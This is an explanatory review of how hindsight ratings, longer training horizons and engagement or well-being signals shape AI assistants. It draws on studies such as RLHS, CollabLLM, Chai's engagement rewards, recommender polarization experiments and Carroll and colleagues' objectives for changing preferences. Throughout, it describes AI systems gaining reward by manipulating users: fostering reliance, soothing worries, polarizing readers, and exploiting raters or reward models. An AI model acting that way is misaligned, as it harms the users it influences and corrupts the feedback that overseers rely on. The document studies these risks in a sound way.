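### Facts, readers and Maya's verdict

In both the shopping and loan experiments, a reader acts on text written by the system in training, and the system earns a reward that depends on what the reader does.

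The shopping assistant could influence which television the customer bought but not the television's features, so it could score well only by leading her to a suitable purchase. Influencing her decision is also part of the assistant's job. In the loan task, the reward itself was wrong because it favoured decisions that matched nationality, and the way to earn it was to influence the reader.

Rating in hindsight is therefore safer when the result is a fact that the system could not influence and is what the designers care about. It then corrects false hopes without giving the system anything new to exploit. If the result depends on a person or model that the system can influence, waiting gives the system more time to do so.

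Maya's case shows the danger. Suppose the developers ignore her immediate ratings and ask her in week 4 to judge the first answer in light of everything that has happened since. Assume her verdict matches her usual week 4 rating.

| Approach | Immediate rating in week 1 | Verdict in week 4 | Effect on Maya, judged by what she wanted at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Frank advice | 3 | 4 | +2 |
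| Fostering reliance | 2 | 5 | −2 |

Maya knows more in week 4, and her later verdict corrects one mistake, since she now prefers frank advice to reassurance. But the assistant has also had more influence on her judgement. It has spent four weeks making her value its help, so she ranks fostering reliance first. Training on her later verdict would therefore select the worst of the three approaches, which training on her immediate rating would avoid.

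A single reply can begin to change a person's judgement. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants who received flattering replies became more convinced that they had been in the right. Someone who kept that belief might look back a month later and conclude that the reply had been wise, even if it had ended a friendship. It is unclear how long the effect lasts.

Developers could reduce this risk by asking for facts instead of a verdict. For instance, they might find out whether Maya handled her next difficult talk with her manager without help. Making her fond of the assistant would not improve that result. But the result would also depend on the manager's mood and on luck, and would cover only part of what she wanted.

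### What better simulators would change

Liang and colleagues expect RLHS to work better as world models become more accurate, because ratings will be based on more realistic results. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that a system that finishes its task in a perfect simulator has much the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator at least gives the system no reason to exploit real-world features that the simulator leaves out.

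Both claims can be true. A more accurate simulation of Maya's month would show more of the harm that reassurance does, but it would also show better how to win her over. Whether hindsight helps depends largely on whether raters would recognise a harm if they saw it. A customer who sees that her television lacks 8K resolution knows something went wrong, so hindsight helps her. The MONA researchers are most concerned about plans whose results look good to everyone who examines them. Showing a rater those results would make her more likely to approve the plan.

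Developers could also use results to train raters without scoring any answer by its own result. A rater who had studied how a thousand earlier conversations turned out might make better predictions about the next one. Neither team tested this. The rater would still score each answer before it had time to affect the person, which is one advantage of prediction. But she would also absorb any flaws in how developers had measured the earlier results. If she had studied verdicts like Maya's in week 4, she would learn that fostering reliance earns high marks.

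### Later work

As of October 2026, no independent replication of RLHS or of the frozen-model experiment appears to have been published. The closest follow-up with real users measures changes in their ratings but doesn't train a model on them. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends. When BITE later detects a related event, such as an email confirming a booking after a conversation about travel, it asks whether the conversation influenced the person's decision and whether they would now rate it differently.

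Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants reconsidered 71 of them. Their ratings changed most on trust and relevance, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants said they changed their minds because they had checked the results or looked at their options again, not just because time had passed.

This agrees with the drop in ratings that Liang and colleagues found, and it comes from people's own decisions instead of assigned tasks. But the evidence is weak. The change in trust had a p-value of 0.045, and participants rated six qualities. If nothing had really changed and the six ratings were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also caution that a detected event doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice, and they don't claim that the later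 rating is the correct one.

Researchers who train AI agents have been using hindsight to improve performance on long tasks. After an attempt ends, *RELACE* (2026) adds the final outcome to the model's prompt and measures how much this changes the probability the model assigns to each action it took. It uses the change to estimate how much credit the action deserves. In *HINT-SD* (2026), an analyser reviews a finished attempt and suggests corrections to particular steps. In one example, it found a missing access token at one step and an undefined variable at the next.

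Both methods score or correct a step using what happened afterwards, which the MONA researchers' rule forbids. The risk seems small when the error is an undefined variable, because the program fails regardless of anyone's opinion of it. The risk would be larger if the agent could influence the check that decides whether it succeeded.

Other developers use the later behaviour of real users as a signal. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLUF, that trains a reward model on live traffic to predict whether users will react positively. RLUF brought gains with real users but created pressure towards reward hacking. The paper's own method instead predicts several kinds of user behaviour, each after a known delay. If the assistant starts to exploit one of these behaviours, developers can identify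 which one and count it against the assistant.

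## Training on whole conversations and long-term measures

Developers can also lengthen the training horizon, so that an answer earns credit for what happens several answers later. Training then rewards an assistant for asking a question now if that leads to better help later. But it can also reward the assistant for changing the person who produces the later results, an incentive that a one-step horizon removes. The danger depends largely on which results the developers count.

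### Comparing finished conversations

When a chatbot lacks the information to answer a question well, it can answer anyway or ask for details. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that a rater can hardly judge which choice is better before seeing how the user reacts and what the chatbot does with the reply. Their method therefore uses preferences between two complete conversations that start from the same prompt.

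Training then has to divide the credit for one preference among ten or so answers. The method gives each answer y, following a conversation x, the value

Q(x, y) = E[chance that the finished conversation beats a rival's] − α × E[drift from the starting model]

The current model, or a close variant of it, conducts the rival conversation from the beginning. The second term is a penalty like the one in standard RLHF. A separate model learns to predict the value from the conversation so far. If an answer raises the predicted chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, training makes that answer more likely, even if nobody would have rated it highly at the time.

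Lang and colleagues tested the method on simulated lessons in which one small language model taught another. Google's Gemini supplied the sample dialogues and the preferences. For comparison, the researchers also trained teachers on single answers in two ways. In the first, the judge compared two answers by their likely effect on the rest of the lesson. This combines far-sighted judgement with a one-step training horizon. In the second, which is similar to simulated hindsight, they let the lesson continue to the end from each answer before comparing the two versions.

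When both teachers were trained with the same RLHF algorithm, Gemini preferred the one trained on whole lessons to the one trained on the judge's forecasts in 55 per cent of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 82 per cent at 3 billion. A smaller judge preferred whole-lesson training to training based on completed lessons 59 per cent of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest that the judge had difficulty predicting the effect of a single answer, and that the completed lessons became a poor guide once training had changed the teacher.

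This is evidence that a longer horizon can do better than forecasts from a mediocre judge. It isn't evidence about learning, because the judge scored things like clarity, enthusiasm and room for questions, and the student was a language model.

In a second task, the model played a car dealer, and its reward was the sale price. Training on preferences between whole conversations produced an average price score of 58.6, about the same as training directly on the price (58.4). The researchers' example of a good long-term move is opening with a price that seems too high. That move helps the dealer at the customer's expense, so training over a longer horizon can make a system better at pursuing a goal that the person talking to it doesn't share.

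### Scoring an answer by where it leads

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applies a longer horizon to writing, coding and mathematics. In one example, a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately wrote one that also discarded common words, which the user hadn't requested. A judge of helpfulness preferred this answer to a reply that first asked about the details. But the simulated user's later corrections didn't fully fix the program, while the questions led to a correct one.

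To give such questions credit, CollabLLM has another language model play the user and continue the conversation for up to w more exchanges. An answer's score is the average, over simulated continuations, of

task success − length penalty + interactivity

The task success score compares the final product with a reference, such as the correct solution to a mathematics problem. The length penalty grows with the amount of text in the conversation, up to 1 point. A language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

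Each answer's score depends on the assistant's later answers and on how the simulated user reacts to them. The training horizon therefore extends w exchanges into the future, so the training is not myopic even though each answer receives only one score. In the ranking by Farquhar and colleagues, this method is close to letting the system finish the task in a simulator.

The table compares Llama-3.1-8B, with instructions to ask clarifying questions, with a version of the same model trained by CollabLLM.

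| Task | Performance with instructions only | Performance after CollabLLM training | Interactivity with instructions only (0 to 100) | Interactivity after CollabLLM training (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to a target article) | 35.0 | 36.8 | 62 | 92 |
| Coding (problems solved) | 11.0% | 13.0% | 34 | 52 |
| Mathematics (problems solved) | 12.5% | 16.5% | 46 | 60 |

The largest gains were in interactivity, which the training rewarded directly. The table also can't show how much of the improvement came from the longer horizon, because the comparison model had no extra training. Wu and colleagues tested that separately on the document task. Training with the same kinds of reward but no simulated future did worse than training that simulated the next one to three exchanges, and simulating two gave a good balance between results and the amount of computing needed.

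On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification of 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent before training. But it also asked more often when it didn't need to, and the share of clear questions that it answered directly fell from 90 to 72 per cent.

In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced time spent by 10.4 per cent. Participants gave their ratings during or just after the conversation, so the study supports the claim that planning ahead improves a single session but does not show how people fare afterwards.

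The assistant has a fairly weak incentive to change the user here, because the simulated user has a fixed goal and the assistant can't alter the target article or the solution to the mathematics problem. It can influence what the user says next, but that is mostly desirable for these tasks, since the user has to explain what she wants. Maya's assistant would be harder to train this way because her conflict with her manager has no reference solution.

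### Benefit and return

Without a reference solution, developers can measure benefit by asking whether people reached their goals or regretted their decisions. They can also measure return, meaning how long people stay and whether they come back. A conversation can do well on one and badly on the other. CollabLLM subtracts points for a long conversation, whereas an engagement reward would add them.

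Chai Research, which runs a chatbot platform, explicitly rewarded engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained a reward model on labels drawn automatically from users' behaviour, then used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this made the average conversation up to 70 per cent longer. It also raised retention by more than 30 per cent for a chatbot built on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Neither conversation length nor retention measures whether users were better off.

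Chai's system chose one reply at a time. Such a choice can still serve a longer-term commercial goal if the score predicts behaviour that the company wants, even if the score doesn't include any later reward.

Whether people return does give some information about whether they benefited. The customer who bought the wrong television may never use that shopping assistant again, so a company that tracks whether users return would notice a failure that her first rating didn't reflect. But people also return out of habit or dependence. In the month-long study by Kirk and colleagues, some participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Someone who has solved her problem, meanwhile, may have no reason to come back. Anderson and colleagues point out that retention targets and usage-based pricing reward continued use even when using the AI less would be better for the user.

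### The record of recommender systems

Developers of recommender systems, which choose videos, posts or products for people, have been experimenting for years with optimising for longer-term results. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, noted that most practical systems estimated immediate engagement and ignored how recommendations affect later behaviour. They proposed using reinforcement learning to increase long-term engagement. In a talk the same year, *Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems*, Boutilier described a large-scale experiment on YouTube with a technique of this kind.

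Clickbait is the clearest argument for training on long-term measures. A misleading title gets clicks but makes users lose trust later, and a system with a one-step horizon learns only from the clicks. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, citing a 2019 talk by Google's Minmin Chen. A longer horizon reduces this form of manipulation because the harm eventually lowers engagement, which lowers the reward. It doesn't help when the harm leaves engagement high.

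Long-term effects are also harder to learn from existing data. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) explains that records of clicks and viewing time cover only items that earlier versions of the system chose to show. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a standard correction, which weights each recorded choice by how much more or less likely the new system is to make it than the old one. For a sequence of choices, these weights are multiplied together, so if the new system is twice as likely to make each of five choices, their combined weight is 32. A few unusual sessions can then dominate what the system learns about long-term effects.

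Researchers have used simulations to study the danger, because nobody can observe real users' preferences directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the system to offer. Some tastes made users' choices more predictable, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users towards those tastes.

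The researchers scored each recommender by users' preferences at the time of each choice, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They also trained versions whose objective included all three scores. The table gives totals over a whole series of recommendations.

| Preferences used for scoring | One-step horizon, engagement only | Long horizon, engagement only | One-step horizon, all three scores | Long horizon, all three scores |
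|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of each choice | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

When only engagement counted, the longer horizon raised engagement by about a third, but users ended up with recommendations that had roughly no value under their original preferences. The one-step system shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. When all three scores counted, the long-horizon system served users' initial preferences best, and could plan ahead to avoid changing them. This supports Ngo's argument that a long horizon is dangerous only with some rewards, though developers of a real system would have to estimate the two extra scores from behaviour.

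Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried that too, using a model of users learned from their recorded choices. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the combined score of the one trained only on engagement, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. They acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that real users may not behave this way.

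*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) reports a more specific strategy. The recommender showed a simulated user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned reward for clicks. The researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more likely to click on articles from their own.

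The recommender first took several steps to infer a user's politics. It then showed left-wing users mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, because seeing these made them click more left-wing articles later. It learned to polarize four of the five kinds of user, all except centrists.

A strongly left-wing user started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking a right-wing one, so showing her the right-wing article reduced expected clicks by 0.3. If 20 left-wing recommendations followed, total expected clicks would still rise if the right-wing article increased her chance of clicking each of them by more than 1.5 percentage points. A recommender with a one-step horizon counts only the immediate click, so it could never gain from showing her the right-wing article.

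Kasirzadeh and Evans used a learning algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, so their result shows what the objective rewards, but not how easily a commercial system would discover the strategy. Their simulation, like the other one, also builds in the weakness that the recommender exploits. The evidence for harm is therefore mostly about incentives, and the evidence that longer horizons help in practice is mostly about engagement, so neither establishes how real users fared.

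### Signals of well-being, from cheapest to most expensive

Anderson and colleagues want developers to train at least one optional assistant mode for long-term well-being. They describe three signals that could support it, which vary widely in cost.

The easiest measure to use is a set of markers that a rater can check in a single answer: whether it helps the user tolerate uncertainty, encourages her to consider the other person's perspective, and offers support without endorsing everything she says. Psychological research has linked such features to well-being, but developers would still need to check that they lead to better outcomes in conversations with an AI.

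These markers keep the training horizon at one step, so the protection against multi-step manipulation remains. They lengthen the judgement horizon indirectly, because the rater relies on what researchers have learned about long-term effects and doesn't need to predict how Maya's month will go. However, an assistant can learn to satisfy the checklist. It might tell Maya that she is in the right and add a sentence about how stressed her manager must be.

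A more expensive option is a value model, which predicts a conversation's eventual outcome from an unfinished transcript. Developers can use its predictions to reward individual answers long before the outcome is known. Suppose, as an invented example, that the outcome counts as 1 if Maya resolves her conflict and 0 if she doesn't, and the value model gives her these chances:

| | Before any answer | After week 1 | After week 2 | After week 3 | Actual outcome after week 4 |
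|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction or outcome | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Reward for that week's answer | – | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.25 | +0.30 |

Each answer's reward is the change that follows it. The four rewards add up to 0.50, the outcome minus the first prediction. The assistant can't affect the first prediction, so it maximises the total by maximising the outcome. This is why Anderson and colleagues say the technique, called potential-based shaping, gives more frequent feedback without changing which behaviour is best. If developers add up these rewards over the month, the training horizon is a month long and the protection against long-term manipulation is lost.

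They could instead credit each answer only with the change immediately after it. That shortens the training horizon to one step, but it may not restore the protection. As with TAMER and MONA, a learner that looks only one step ahead still acts like one with a long horizon if its scores already include accurate long-run values. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) deliberately uses this effect by estimating the long-run value achieved under an existing recommender, adding it to the immediate reward, and updating the estimate as the system improves.

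Whether using a value model gives up the protection therefore depends on what the model has learned to predict. If developers trained it on conversations with human advisers to predict whether people resolved their conflicts, and then left it unchanged, the assistant would have little opportunity to influence what the model rewards, though it could still exploit the model's mistakes. If developers kept retraining the model to predict how the assistant's own users would later rate it, the scores would start to reward the assistant for making users rely on it, like those of an overseer who predicts Maya's later ratings.

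The most expensive signal to collect comes from comparing whole trajectories and preferring conversations that ended in less regret or greater clarity. The method of Lang and colleagues has the same structure but uses an AI judge's preferences instead of real outcomes. Developers no longer have to decide which answer caused the result, but they have to follow people over time. Because the training horizon covers the whole trajectory, this approach loses the protection against long-term manipulation that rating single answers provides. An assistant could reduce reported regret by giving better advice or by persuading people that they had nothing to regret.

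Anderson and colleagues recognise that training on whole conversations and long-term measures can go wrong. They propose separate targets for helpfulness, truthfulness and user agency, with explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. These limits would require someone to recognise manipulation, whereas rating single answers protects against long-term manipulation without anyone having to detect it. They also suggest using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only after validation. Critics worry about noise and the loss of privacy. The reply is that companies already optimise for engagement without checking its long-term effects.

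### What developers train on and what they monitor

A signal affects training directly only if developers turn it into a reward. OpenAI says it did this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. Users gave those ratings to individual answers, so this doesn't show that OpenAI trained on long-term outcomes.

OpenAI has described its longer-term measures as things it tracks. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company said it cared less about time spent than about whether people left having done what they came for, which is a measure of benefit. It also said it paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign of usefulness.

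In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. A developer can use such a test to block a release without rewarding the model for changing what users later say or do.

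Monitoring can still bring back the selection effect that Krueger and colleagues found if a company uses return rates to choose which version to keep. Using return rates only to investigate unexpected changes creates much less selection pressure.

In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert suggests that developers may in future tune models on implicit feedback, such as a user requesting a new answer, closing the tab or writing an angry message. He warns that reinforcement learning tends to exploit a reward more readily as it becomes more specific. A closed tab is also ambiguous, since Maya might close hers because the advice was useless or because she was ready to talk to her manager. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose whether they optimise each mode for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, which would let outsiders check the mode's behaviour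 against its stated purpose.

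## Whose judgement counts when a system can change the person

Suppose developers knew exactly what a person thought of her assistant at every moment. They would still have to decide which of her judgements to train on, because the assistant may have shaped the later ones. Carroll and colleagues (2024) assume this complete knowledge and still find no general rule that avoids both harmful influence and excessive caution.

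A conversation can change the standards people judge by. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a control group with people whom a chatbot had steered towards stricter or more lenient moral judgements. The shifts in judgement lasted at least 14 days, and the paper warns that users might not notice such influence. The participants were judging moral questions, not the chatbot, so this is only indirect evidence about how they would later rate its answers.

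People may also lose the skill they need to judge an assistant. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who first became more productive with AI and then gradually lost expertise. They point out that people need this expertise to check an AI system's work. A specialist who had lost some of it would be a less reliable judge of whether the system had helped her. Denton and colleagues attribute only part of such long-term harm to immediate ratings.

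### Alice and Derek

Two invented cases from Carroll and colleagues show why neither the earlier nor the later judgement is always the right one to follow.

Alice has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant's developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly content and approves of what the assistant did, but it would have horrified her when she made the first request.

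In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never gets round to it, though his assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score each step of it at −10.

Most people would probably side with the earlier Alice, who saw a danger that her assistant later taught her to ignore. It is harder to side with the earlier Derek, because someone else has to live the life he chose.

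### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give a system when the way a person scores its actions can change. The last column shows what each objective favours in Derek's case.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What speaks for it | How it fails | Does the assistant push Derek to write? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | She is the one living through that moment | It pays to turn her into someone who gives higher scores | No |
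| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | People often judge better in retrospect | It pays to shape the final judge | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Changing her scores later gains nothing directly | It can lock in her early views or lead her into a life she will hate | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | The versions of her that would have developed without the system | It allows for ordinary changes of mind | It ignores improvements that only the system could bring about, and can still reward influence | Yes |
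| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system leaves her development unchanged | It rules out influence | It also rules out helping her to change, and may leave little to do | No |
| Myopic reward | The person at the current step only | Later scores play no part | Influence that scores well at once still pays, and the system is less capable | Yes |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that the developers consider correct | It works if they choose well | Someone has to choose, and the system may still move her away from that version | Depends on the version |
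| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of her that could come about | None of them would prefer the system's absence | Often only inaction qualifies | No |

### The first judgement, the last and the current one

Initial reward seems safe because the assistant can't raise its score by changing the person who judges it. In Alice's case, the assistant would keep refusing her fast food. That would protect her from being soothed out of her worries, but the assistant would still refuse if she recovered or changed her mind after thinking it over. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and give the example of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that maximised his initial judgement would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

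Derek's case shows that initial reward can also favour changing the person. The ambitious Derek gives a poet's life a high score, and his later misery doesn't count, so the assistant pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

Final reward counts only the person's judgement at the end, on the grounds that people see things more clearly afterwards. Because it ignores their earlier judgements, an assistant that can change the person can, in effect, choose its judge. Final reward favours soothing Alice, since the contented Alice gives the verdict. With Derek, the best policy is to push him to write poetry until the last step and then stop. He then goes back to longing to be a poet and approves of all the earlier steps.

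Training with a one-step horizon optimises myopic reward. This rewards Alice's assistant for calming her if she enjoys that today, and for ordering the fast food once she asks for it, but not for making her easier to please next month. It also rewards pushing Derek, because he welcomes the push at the time and becomes unhappy later.

Carroll and colleagues say that standard RLHF fits two of these descriptions. It resembles myopic reward if each answer counts as one step. It resembles final reward if each token counts as a step, because the rater scores the answer only after reading all of it, and by then it may have persuaded her. In their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, final reward makes manipulation the best policy even at a horizon of one step.

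Developers may also misjudge whether a system is myopic, since one-step scores can include long-term predictions. Carroll and colleagues cite YouTube's recommender, which was described in 2016 as choosing each video by the viewing time it predicted for the rest of the session.

### A veto for every version of the person

Real-time reward adds up scores from different versions of a person as if they all used the same scale. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the system can either influence someone or leave him alone. His original self scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. His influenced self scores being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20, so both selves would rather be left alone. Yet over four steps, leaving him alone earns 20 points, while influencing him for three steps and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 65. The system changes him against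 the wishes of both selves because his influenced self gives higher scores.

Unambiguous desirability avoids such comparisons. Let θ stand for a version of the person, and let V_θ(π) be the total score that this version would expect to give if the system followed policy π throughout. Let π₀ be the policy of always doing nothing. Then π is unambiguously desirable if

V_θ(π) ≥ V_θ(π₀) for every version θ that could come about

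Each version of the person compares having the system only with not having it, on her own scale, and any version can veto it. Several policies may pass, so the full objective, ParetoUD, then selects one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off.

The standard sometimes permits action. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor thinks staying undecided is the worst outcome, and would still think so after becoming a cook or a teacher, so the assistant may encourage either career.

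The possible versions of a person rarely all agree on a policy. Doing nothing always passes because it ties with itself, but any other policy needs the consent of every version. The more ways a system can change someone, the more possible versions of her might object. A very persuasive assistant could therefore have fewer permitted actions than a less persuasive one.

Maya's case shows how this happens. Her scores from the start are the ones used throughout the example, and zero stands for having no assistant. The second column, also invented, shows what her scores would be if the assistant had made her dependent on it.

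| | Maya at the start | Maya if she came to rely on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0 |
| Reassurance | −1 | +1 |
| Frank advice | +2 | −3 |
| Fostering reliance | −2 | +2 |

The Maya who begins the conversation vetoes both reassurance and fostering reliance. The reliant Maya vetoes frank advice, because she would rather have no assistant than one that tells her to write her own messages. With these numbers, choosing among the three approaches at random also fails, whatever the probabilities, so inaction is the only option left.

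The reliant Maya has a vote because the assistant could have created her. She blocks the advice that would have helped, even though she would never exist if the assistant gave it. Developers might exclude her as a product of manipulation, and frank advice would then pass. But this would require them to decide which versions of a person are legitimate, a judgement the standard was meant to avoid.

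Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general formula can make that judgement. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer could nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has more energy she'll want such nudges even for times when she is tired. Her case has the same actions, changes and scores as Bob's. Anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana, but that nobody should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, must be relying on something other than those numbers.

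### Limits on influence, and how a change came about

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that unambiguous desirability would often recommend inaction in real situations. They consider influence unavoidable and not bad in itself, so they propose to limit it. Their method compares the person's preferences under the system with those she would have developed under some baseline, then caps both the total difference over time and the difference at any one step.

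A cap would restrain Alice's assistant even if she were happy with the result. It would equally restrain a tutor who changed a student's interests for the better, unless someone set a higher limit for tutors. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the limits. They suggest that the right baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor, and acknowledge that no intervention doesn't work as a baseline when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

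They also require that the person, looking back from the end, doesn't reject what happened. Alice doesn't reject it, so this test has the same weakness as final reward. Another of their conditions may help more: the system must not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate. This would stop an assistant from telling Alice that her diet was harmless, but it wouldn't stop one from teaching her to care less about the facts without changing her beliefs about them.

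*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a similar distinction. A system can aim at what a person would want if she were better informed, but that doesn't determine what it should do when her informed preferences change.

Another approach is to ask how a change came about. In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues had to separate distorted value judgements from ordinary changes of mind. They don't count it as distortion if an assistant helps someone articulate values she already held, or if correcting a factual mistake leads her to revise her position. By these criteria, if Maya came to see her conflict differently because she learned what her manager actually said, the change would be her own.

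This matches how people usually tell teaching from manipulation, but it is hard to apply. A classifier has only the conversation as evidence, and if Alice is content, the conversation would show few signs of manipulation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists as an open question how to tell whether an assistant is giving someone genuine moral help or subtly manipulating them.

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could learn to help people acceptably without a theory of which self should count, as people already do for one another.

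### A mode that people choose

Anderson and colleagues leave much of the decision to the user. They want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that it optimises and evaluates for long-term well-being. They model it on the mentor who doesn't praise every idea and the therapist who doesn't accept every story a client brings.

The user would pick one of three roles for the assistant. A concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her when it matters. Before choosing, she would read a plain description of when the assistant will push back and how it handles risky requests. When it pushes back, it must briefly explain why, citing her stated goals or the evidence. She can overrule it, change the goal or switch roles at any time.

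The assistant would also watch for patterns across the conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance or growing dependence on it for ordinary decisions. It could then slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether she wants a different mode. If the stakes were higher, it could suggest outside help.

### Four objections

Some people think training on immediate preferences is the right default because it produces assistants that most people find easy to use, whereas an assistant that aims at a user's long-term good may seem intrusive or moralising. Anderson and colleagues reply that they want to add a coaching mode, not replace the default. That answers the objection but limits the proposal's reach, because the people who most enjoy being told they are right may be the least likely to choose that mode.

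Others doubt that anyone can measure long-term well-being well enough to train on it. Follow-up surveys reach only some users, their answers may be biased, and collecting them on a large scale could become surveillance. Anderson and colleagues note that companies already optimise for engagement. They want to collect as little data as possible, with consent, and suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. But Alice would fill in that questionnaire after her assistant had soothed her, and she might score well even with better privacy and less noise.

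The paternalism objection is that any such mode imposes someone's contested idea of a good life. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which Anderson and colleagues consider complementary to their work, discusses when a system may resist what a person says she wants, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing. To limit paternalism, Anderson and colleagues rely on choice, reversibility and openness about the mode's aims. They concede that some paternalism remains, because defaults, labels and the way the menu is framed can still steer people. They want auditors to examine those too.

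A company might instead leave training alone and change only the product around the model, for example by adding a menu of roles or a reminder to take a break. This is faster and easier to govern, but Anderson and colleagues predict that such features will be in constant conflict with a model trained to please, and that later optimisation may gradually weaken them. The CollabLLM experiments offer some support, since training did better than instructions alone, but they didn't test whether product features weaken over time.

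### Whether consent at the start is enough

If Maya chooses the coach in week 1, she has agreed to hear things she won't like. Her agreement is a good answer to the complaint that frank advice overrides her wishes, but a weaker answer to concerns about later influence, because the coach may have changed her judgement by the time she uses her right to overrule it.

That right works well for Derek, who could ask for a coach to make him a poet, discover that he hates the life, and call the coach off. But the same right exposes Alice to harm. After an assistant has spent months calming her fears, she will release it from its promise to refuse fast food, so it never has to break that promise. Removing the right would protect Alice's first request but keep Derek in a life he hates. Neither of them can know at the start whether the right will help or harm them.

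A person's change of mind deserves more trust when it couldn't increase the assistant's reward. If Alice's doctor tells her that she has recovered and she then orders a burger, the decision is hers. If her assistant was trained with rewards for her later satisfaction, the same order is suspect. Consent therefore protects people better when their later choices, such as overruling the coach or switching to the concierge, don't affect the assistant's reward. Scoring each answer against fixed markers of good advice would meet that condition, but training on whole conversations that end in less regret would not, because Maya's own later reports would determine the reward.

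Developers could ask for consent again every few weeks, but someone whose views the system has locked in may simply confirm them. Carroll and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss retraining a system on a person's updated preferences. Asking Maya again would work better if someone other than the assistant asked and showed her what she wrote at the beginning. In week 4, she would read that she had wanted to handle her next conflict by herself. She might still prefer to keep asking the assistant, but she would make that choice with evidence it hadn't selected for her.
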